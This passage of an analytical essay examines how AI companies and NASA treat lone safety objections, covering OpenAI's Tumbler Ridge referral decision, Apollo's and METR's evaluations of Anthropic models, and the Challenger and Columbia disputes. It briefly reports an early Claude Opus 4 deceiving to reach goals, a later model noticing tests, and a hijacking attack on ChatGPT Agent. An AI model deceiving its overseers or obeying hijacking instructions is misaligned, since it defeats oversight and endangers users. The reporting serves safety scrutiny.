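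A reviewer could have applied OpenAI's test correctly and still rejected the warning. The shooting took place eight months after the ban, so the danger may well have been credible in June 2025 without being imminent. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a means or a time. This suggests that the lack of such details had previously counted against a referral. If so, the worried staff would have had to prove the danger with details that a would-be attacker has good reason to leave out.

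### Who overruled whom?

Accounts differ on who decided against a report. The Decoder and Mother Jones (2026) attribute the decision to the company's management, and The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says that leaders overruled staff who had recommended a report. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that the dozen staff debated the question and made the decision themselves. Several of these articles rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation, so they don't independently confirm one another.

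The people suing OpenAI give a third version, which Bond (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. They allege that the company's investigators judged that the user posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it, but it makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it without direct knowledge.

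Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He denied that political or public relations concerns played any part, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not name the person who made the final decision.

These versions imply different remedies. If the staff settled the matter among themselves, a few worried people failed to convince their peers, and a rule of escalation by default would at least have put the question to someone senior. If senior managers made the decision, the alarm had already reached them and escalation did not help. If the plaintiffs are right, the specialists agreed with one another and people outside their team overruled them, so this was not a lone alarm.

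### Why the bar was high

OpenAI had serious reasons to demand a lot of evidence. O'Leary cited the privacy of the vast majority of its users, hundreds of millions of people, who use ChatGPT responsibly. The company also pointed out in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people discuss violence with ChatGPT for fictional, historical and political reasons. A mistaken report could send armed police to the home of a teenager who was writing a crime story and had no say in the review.

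By contrast, a company that mistakenly delays a model bears much of the harm itself. So it is more justified in demanding strong evidence from staff who want to report a user than from staff who want to postpone a release.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued that companies should have to publish their standards for escalating such cases and the total number of reports they make to the authorities. He suggested that the government could develop uniform standards if people found the published ones too strict.

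OpenAI has since reduced the evidence it needs to refer an account to the police, though in April 2026 it still described its test as one of "imminent and credible" risk. It began revising its criteria with outside experts some months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026, and mental health and behavioural specialists now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. The looser criteria make that plausible, though it is easier to say in hindsight.

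### The lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. In September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, which added the claims about Lehane. British Columbia also sued the company that month for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

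OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss the victims' cases. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

In a smaller dispute, OpenAI and Altman bore the burden of proof for keeping the user's chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 the judge ruled they had not "met their burden" of showing compelling reasons, and ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December. Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay private for now. The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the chats looked, but they probably won't show who at OpenAI made the decision.

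### The alarms that came to nothing

In both cases the staff turned out to have good reason to worry. A case in which a company overruled an alarm and nothing bad followed would be a useful comparison, but such cases are hard to find. Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, comes fairly close. Many programmers thought it was worse than the previous version because it made things up and behaved strangely, but Lambert judged these problems minor. A tester who had called the model "slightly off" would have been right, and Anthropic would still have lost little by releasing it. However, Lambert does not report that anyone at Anthropic objected.

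Few cases are publicly known in which staff were overruled and no harm followed, partly because cases usually become public after something goes wrong. OpenAI wrote its post-mortem on GPT-4o because the launch had gone wrong. Journalists investigated the Tumbler Ridge decision because people had died, and the lawsuits may force the release of more details. When a company overrules a tester and the launch goes well, the company has no reason to publish anything, and the tester may be glad to forget the matter.

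Suppose one company overrules 40 alarms and another overrules 4, and 2 prove right at each. An overruled alarm was right 5 per cent of the time at the first company and 50 per cent of the time at the second, but if only the correct alarms make the news, the two companies look identical from outside. The GPT-4o and Tumbler Ridge cases show that a company can overrule a correct alarm for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. Estimating how often lone alarms are correct would also require knowing how many others the company overruled without consequence.

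OpenAI could supply some of the missing numbers. By the time of its post-mortem, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' unease about the April update was a strong warning if they had said that only that update felt off, but very weak evidence of a problem if they had said the same about every update. OpenAI has not published what they said about the others.

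Some correct alarms are also never proven right. Users noticed the April update quickly because its flattery was absurd and easy to share in a screenshot. If a model slightly worsened the judgment of millions of people, a tester might sense it and be overruled, and people might never trace the harm to the model.

Alarms that a company acts on are also hard to evaluate. In 2020, some OpenAI staff thought it was risky to let the company's technology be used by Replika, an app for creating AI companions, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the two companies eventually parted ways, and that in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Whatever part the warnings played, no one can now count the harm that the split prevented.

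A better record would include every alarm, regardless of what happened afterwards. After the shooting, Canada's government asked OpenAI to re-examine chats it had flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Altman told the minister that OpenAI was already doing this. Such a review could show how many past cases OpenAI would refer to the police under the looser criteria, but learning how many of those users were ever dangerous would take more work.

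OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, about two a day. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether the new bar for referrals is too low or still too high without knowing how many referrals uncovered a real threat and how many other cases staff considered and dropped.

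## What force does an outside evaluator's disagreement have?

An outside evaluator can advise an AI company against releasing a model, but the company's executives decide whether to release it. Companies have acted fastest when an evaluator showed them a specific fault they could fix, and have changed much less when an evaluator told them their argument for safety was weak.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

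In 2025 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model deceived people so often when deception would help it reach a goal that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May and published Apollo's advice in the model's system card.

Apollo had tested an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. Anthropic's staff had also seen similar behaviour in early versions. They thought the model was too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, and discovered that they had accidentally left out some training data meant to prevent this. After more training, they judged the problem largely solved. Anthropic also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal at all costs, and Apollo thought the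 model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

Anthropic reported no second assessment by Apollo, so the company relied on its own judgment that the final version was safe enough to release. A retest would probably have taken less work than the first test, because Apollo had already written the scenarios.

An outside evaluator's warning can therefore become outdated quickly. Apollo had evidence of a specific danger, but once Anthropic retrained the model, that evidence concerned a version nobody planned to release. Without access to the new version, Apollo could not determine whether its warning still applied.

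Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think the results meant much. Learning more would have taken substantial further experiments, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model in February. Apollo's uncertainty counted neither for nor against the release, but it would have delayed the launch if Anthropic had needed an outside evaluator's approval.

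### METR rejects an argument and accepts its conclusion

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI able to do its own research could advance weapons, or AI itself, faster than people could respond. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they were no longer informative. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

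The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 40 per cent. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the survey would still have looked unanimous and reassuring.

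Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it had seen only summaries of the follow-ups. Still, the five had to defend their answers, while nobody asked the other 11 to explain theirs.

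METR also thought Anthropic had ruled out too little. If AI ran every experiment while people only chose the direction of research, progress could become dangerously fast before any model fully replaced the researchers.

METR published its findings in May 2026. It did not think Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion", but it agreed with the conclusion. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the relevant fields, and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so in months of public use.

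An evaluator can object that a developer has not shown its model to be safe, or make the stronger objection that the evaluator has shown the model to be dangerous. METR made the weaker objection about Opus 4.6, and Apollo made something close to the stronger one about the early version of Opus 4. If Anthropic had needed to prove safety from its own report before launching, METR's objection would have been enough to stop the launch, even though METR thought the model very unlikely to cause this kind of catastrophe. If METR had needed to prove danger, it would have had no case. The argument over launching the space shuttle Challenger also depended on whether safety or danger had to be proved.

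METR's agreement with the conclusion also vindicates Anthropic less than it seems to. Months of uneventful public use can be reassuring, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

METR's grading system made its criticism look milder. METR calls a problem "critical" only if the problem makes it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It already believed the conclusion because of outside evidence, so it called the worst flaws "significant", and an executive who looked only for critical problems would have found none. Without that evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some of the flaws critical if the answers fell short.

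METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the unanswered question, and dropped that objection from an updated review. It also recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording, an answer such as "less than 1 per cent", and closer attention to early signs of faster progress. By August, Anthropic was reporting on such signs, though it may have planned to anyway.

### 1.97 or 2?

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI capabilities to improve at double the normal pace. The company must "observe or expect" the doubling, but it only has to find it *plausible* that automation is a substantial cause, which is a much lower standard of proof.

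In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

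In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the "early warning threshold". The disagreement was mild. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR complained that Anthropic had sounded surer in public than it was in private.

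On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarised the main figures. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, partly using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

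| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Benchmark index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

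With this much uncertainty, nobody could reliably tell 1.97 from 2. If we treat the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough statement of probability, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure was 2 or more. An evaluator would lose if it had to show that a doubling was more likely than not, as would a company that had to rule one out with 95 per cent confidence.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very unsure. Its team was also not unanimous about the overall pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She was writing in November about the latest evidence, so her view is compatible with METR's more cautious judgment about July.

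### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic changed its position within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a filing. Zinner compared successive versions of that filing. In an amended version of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

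It is hard to tell how much METR influenced this decision. METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, so the company could have known METR's views long before they were public. But Anthropic had started to warn investors before METR published, and the reason it gave was about the future. It did not concede that its models had crossed the threshold by July. However, Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

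The determination also did not require Anthropic to stop releasing models. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with measures such as ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI will search for signs of trouble. It also promises a full outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and contains significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

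METR and Anthropic were arguing over a threshold that determines, among other things, when outside review becomes compulsory, and Anthropic judges when it has met that threshold. It is still unclear whether the review is compulsory now. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. If the threshold is met only because of models that don't exist yet, Anthropic could argue that none of its current models is highly capable and that the duty to get outside review has not begun.

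### What a reviewer may publish

In a full outside review, Anthropic asks the reviewer to assess whether the risk report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, to say where they disagree, and to suggest how to reduce the risks. It also asks whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any hide something material to a disagreement. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, and may include complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

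METR had less freedom than this in its earlier reviews. In May it was bound by a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were also bound by a nondisclosure agreement with a veto when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summed up their review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

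| METR's 2026 review | Published | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | May | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | 20 October | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Automated research, August report | 5 November | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
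| Acceleration of research at Anthropic | 5 November | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic never used its vetoes on these reviews. A veto in the spring would have been awkward because Anthropic had let METR tell people that a review was under way, and outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block a report may still soften it in advance, and no one outside could detect that. Jurkovic and colleagues said they changed some minor wording and improved a method after feedback from Anthropic, but did not change any of their conclusions.

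The heaviest redactions came once METR was freer to state its conclusions, probably because it had seen far more. Anthropic had given it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of how it trains them, and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but often could not show readers why it had reached them. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

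The redactions create a problem with the burden of production. METR can produce its evidence to Anthropic's executives, who already have it, but not to the investors, legislators or rival experts who might press them to act on it. Anthropic reasonably argues that the details could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was measuring. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but suggested that Congress should obtain the full version. Giving a confidential copy to someone with authority over the company would address this problem of access better than another public summary.

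### Reviews that arrive after the release

Most of these disagreements came too late to affect a launch. METR began its official review of the February risk report on 6 March, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished both versions of the review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

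Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its review of the misalignment section 67 days after the report, and its review of the automated research section 83 days after the report. The second review, in November, was part of a much larger investigation, but a review that takes 12 weeks can easily be about a model that the company has already replaced.

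Under Anthropic's written rules, even an outside review finished on time would normally come after the executives' decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a report after the executives have approved it. Anthropic sends the report to the outside reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and trust, then asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later. That would be an improvement, though the executives could still have made their decision first.

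The trust can ask for an outside review of all or part of a risk report even when no rule requires one, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. This could help a lone objector inside Anthropic. If the trust read her criticism and wanted another opinion, it could get one without the chief executive's agreement. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn its findings, and asking for one does not pause anything.

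### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that there were six of them and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

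The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they can object earlier. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they would be able to watch models during training, follow deployment decisions and talk directly to staff. Before Anthropic's staff answered the survey, an embedded evaluator could have pointed out that its lowest option covered every chance from 0 to 50 per cent, when adding finer options would have taken a few minutes. But Anthropic did not offer evaluators the power to hold a release, and said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models.

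It also admitted that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. METR took no payment for its autumn investigation, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. An evaluator with that much invested in a partnership has more to lose from disagreeing publicly, so its silence is probably weaker evidence that it agrees.

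Better access won't settle every dispute. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. If a claim is too vague to refute, an evaluator can say only that the company hasn't proved it. Anthropic's present rules let the company proceed despite that objection, though it may be embarrassing.

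### A government tester at OpenAI

Developers respond faster when an evaluator finds a concrete fault. In 2025 OpenAI let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the AI. The attack worked about half the time, and in some circumstances it could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

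CAISI had no power to keep the product off the market, but it didn't need that power because engineers could run the attack and see it succeed. They therefore had little reason to argue about who bore the burden of persuasion. If CAISI had instead complained that OpenAI's safety case relied on a badly worded survey, it would presumably have waited longer for an answer.

METR has sometimes put a burden of production on OpenAI. When it tested GPT-5 before release in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the tests could be trusted. According to the *Progress Report* (2025) from METR, OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A refusal to answer would have left METR less able to call the model safe, though it would not have shown that GPT-5 was dangerous. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve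 METR's account of that evaluation before it was published.

By early 2026, OpenAI had accepted looser terms. It joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the four companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic had applied similar terms in November, and readers lost most of the key evidence. But that evidence concerned how Anthropic speeds up its research, which rivals have much more to gain from learning.

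## How do spaceflight and nuclear engineering treat a lone objection?

METR told Anthropic that the company's report had not shown a model to be safe, and the model stayed on the market. Engineers working for NASA have had similar arguments with their managers for decades, and two of those arguments ended in accidents that each destroyed a space shuttle and killed all seven people aboard. NASA normally required those who wanted to fly to show that the flight was safe, but before both accidents the worried engineers found that they had to show it was dangerous.

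NASA has since changed its procedures. An engineer who objects today can take the dispute as far as the head of the agency, though she still can't stop a launch alone.

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. If a seal failed, burning gas could escape through the side of the rocket. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff about whether Challenger should launch the next morning. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident, later reconstructed the discussion from testimony.

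Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. They recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the temperature of the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, when more hot gas had leaked past a seal than on any other flight. The limit rested on that experience, and they had no test showing the temperature at which a seal would fail. They also had to admit that gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's expert on the seals, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".

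Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote.

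Lund told the commission that he was used to convincing NASA that the boosters were ready. During the phone call that night, the burden of persuasion shifted without anyone saying so. Lund felt he had to convince NASA that the boosters weren't ready, but, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

The engineers would have had a much stronger case if they had used the data better. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and because damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather, temperature seemed not to matter much. The commission also counted the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. Thiokol had the data for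 this comparison, but its engineers had only a few hours to prepare. Delaying the launch by a day or two might have given someone time to think of it.

Mulloy's demand for numbers was not unusual. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, argued that the managers were applying NASA's ordinary standards for a technical argument, and that Thiokol's own engineers had accepted earlier seal damage as a tolerable risk. I find no reason to

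 doubt their good faith. But a standard that suits a routine review can fail when the only people who see a danger have one evening to measure it.

The objection also stopped too low in the organisation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a manager in Utah signed it and faxed it over. The officials who made the final decision never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Escalation by default might have saved the crew, though it would have added little in the GPT-4o case.

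### Columbia's missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers could see the impact on film, but not whether it had damaged the wing. They wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests for images.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the photographs. She found nobody who did, partly because the engineers had not used the shuttle programme's official channels, and NASA withdrew its request to the military. The engineers then believed they had to show a "mandatory" need. That would have meant showing that the wing was probably damaged, which they could not do without the photographs. The board called their position "a reversal of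 the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe".

Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, after hot gas entered through a hole in the wing.

These engineers had asked for much less than Thiokol's had. They wanted pictures, and getting them would not have delayed or ended the mission. Asking for information ought to require far less support than asking for a halt. The pictures could also have mattered, because a later NASA study for the board found that rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

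### Engineers outside the programme

The board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, slides from NASA's Goddard centre). NASA first tried a system of specially appointed "warrant holders", then settled on three lines of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health.

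These people work alongside a project but report through a separate chain. A NASA directive (2024), set to expire in December 2025, required the agency to fund them independently of the project. Managers at their own centre signed their performance reviews. These arrangements gave them more protection than members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have. The separation wasn't complete, because a project manager still had to agree on who became the project's engineering authority.

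When a decision left some safety risk, the relevant authorities had to formally agree to it, and the people who would take the risk, such as astronauts, had to consent. An authority who refused had no veto, because the dispute could go up to the head of NASA.

### Two "no go" votes

NASA's new arrangements faced a public test in 2006, in a dispute before shuttle mission STS-121 over 37 small foam ramps on Discovery's fuel tank. The largest piece known to have broken off one weighed 0.121 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that destroyed Columbia, but studies suggested that larger pieces could come loose. Some engineers wanted to redesign the ramps before the flight, while most managers preferred to fix them two or three missions later. NASA had already removed another, larger ramp, and many of these managers wanted to fly with that change before making a second major one.

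Chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both voted "no go". The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that they signed the flight certificate but crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and added notes explaining why. O'Connor said he had voted no partly to make sure the decision reached Administrator Michael Griffin. Griffin decided to launch.

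The two officials had support elsewhere in the agency. Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* describes a safety panel at Marshall and a group of propulsion engineers who also rated the danger as probable and potentially catastrophic. Griffin replied that he could not accept every recommendation from his staff, "especially since they don't all agree".

Scolese and O'Connor thought the risk to the shuttle was unacceptable but the risk to the crew was not, so they did not press their objection further. If foam damaged Discovery during launch, the astronauts could inspect it in orbit, shelter on the International Space Station and wait for a rescue flight. Separating the two risks made the disagreement much easier to settle, because it left only the question of whether to risk an expensive vehicle, and both men accepted that Griffin could decide that.

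Discovery flew in July and returned safely. But in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, called the flight a near miss because foam from the ramps came off and narrowly missed a wing. He also wrote that NASA's simulations had put the chance of the ramps causing a disaster at about 1 in 100.

A safe return is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. Suppose that before the flight someone thought the chance of disaster was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. One safe flight would lower their probability that it was 1 in 10 only from 50 to about 48 per cent, whereas a disaster would raise it to 91 per cent.

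Even a long run of successes can mislead. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. Over the whole program, 2 of 135 flights were lost. Wattles's *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* compares that record with an early NASA estimate of about 1 in 100,000. If every flight had carried the historical risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 70 per cent.

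### How Formal Dissent works

In 2007 NASA added a procedure for such disputes to its project rules and called it the Dissenting Opinion process. In 2020 it renamed the procedure Formal Dissent and added a faster way to take a dissent to top leadership.

Under the 2024 directive, a team member who has considered a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for a substantive disagreement that the person thinks is important enough for higher managers to decide. NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), excluded complaints such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it". However, under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, only the dissenter could judge whether an issue was important enough, so a manager had no authority to dismiss it as trivial.

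The dissenter has to give reasons. According to the 2007 slides, a dissent had to rest on "a sound rationale (not on unyielding opposition)", while Hyde and colleagues described the process as "data-driven" and expected "a well-supported argument". Both impose a burden of production, but the second sounds heavier. Boisjoly had a sound rationale, since he could explain how cold would affect the rubber and point out that the worst leak had occurred on the coldest flight, but a manager who insisted on data might still have turned him away. OpenAI's testers, who reported only that GPT-4o felt slightly off, would probably have met neither standard.

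Next, both sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, their different positions, the likely consequences and each side's recommendations. A representative of each view approves the memo before it goes to the next manager up, and the manager above that one is also notified. If time is short, the two sides can present the case orally and write it up afterwards.

NASA's reason for the joint memo was that writing a dispute down makes it less personal and sometimes resolves it. The memo also makes it harder for a manager to soften a sharp objection when passing it on, which could happen under Anthropic's rules. But the dissenter needs her opponent's cooperation to write the memo, and the procedure set no deadline, so an opponent could stall for days by arguing over which facts were agreed.

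The higher manager gives the dissenter a written decision, which stays in the project's records. If she is still dissatisfied, she can appeal level by level to the Administrator. The head of a NASA centre can ask for a quicker route. Contractors have these rights only where their contracts include them, so an engineer in Boisjoly's position would need to check the contract.

A dissent does not automatically stop work at NASA. The agency prefers to resolve it before acting on the disputed decision, but a project manager may "proceed at risk" while the appeal continues, as long as the next level of management knows. Under the rules NASA described in 2007, the safety chief could suspend any activity in an extreme case.

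If the biosecurity tester from the earlier example worked under these rules, her three worrying sessions would easily count as a reason. She and a colleague who disagreed would present the case to a senior manager before the launch, and a more senior manager would know about it. She wouldn't have to persuade two of her four colleagues first, but the launch could still go ahead on time.

Formal Dissent can also help the people who want to proceed. Hyde and colleagues complained about "churn", in which an argument drags on after a decision because nobody files a dissent that would force an answer, or someone delays the project by threatening to file one. A recorded decision gives both sides a clear end to the argument, at least until new evidence appears.

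### The worry about "phantom issues"

Examining an objection takes time even if it turns out to be wrong. NASA raised this problem after a dispute about the X-43A, an uncrewed experimental aircraft designed to fly at several times the speed of sound. The first one failed in flight in 2001. Before the second flight, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, an independent group that the agency created after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, received a dissent by email. According to the dissent, the project had not fully analysed the first failure or properly established how ground tests related to real flights, and had left known errors in its test data.

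The centre arranged for an existing independent review to examine the concerns, rather than starting a new investigation, and then checked that the review had answered them. In its record of lessons from the case, NASA praised this approach and wanted to encourage dissent. But it warned that a policy for handling dissent had to consider the "potential for large resource commitment working phantom issues", meaning dangers that don't exist.

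That is a reasonable worry, though NASA gave no figure for how many such issues it had pursued or what they had cost. The X-43A case also suggests a way to limit the expense, since adding three questions to an independent review already under way costs much less than starting another. AI companies that bring in outside evaluators before a release could likewise pass a lone warning to them.

### The Artemis II heat shield

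In 2022 NASA's Artemis I mission sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. The capsule came back with pieces missing from its heat shield, which protects it as it re-enters the atmosphere. NASA's internal watchdog reported unexpected damage in more than 100 places and said that this and other faults posed "significant risks" to a future crew (NASA OIG, 2024).

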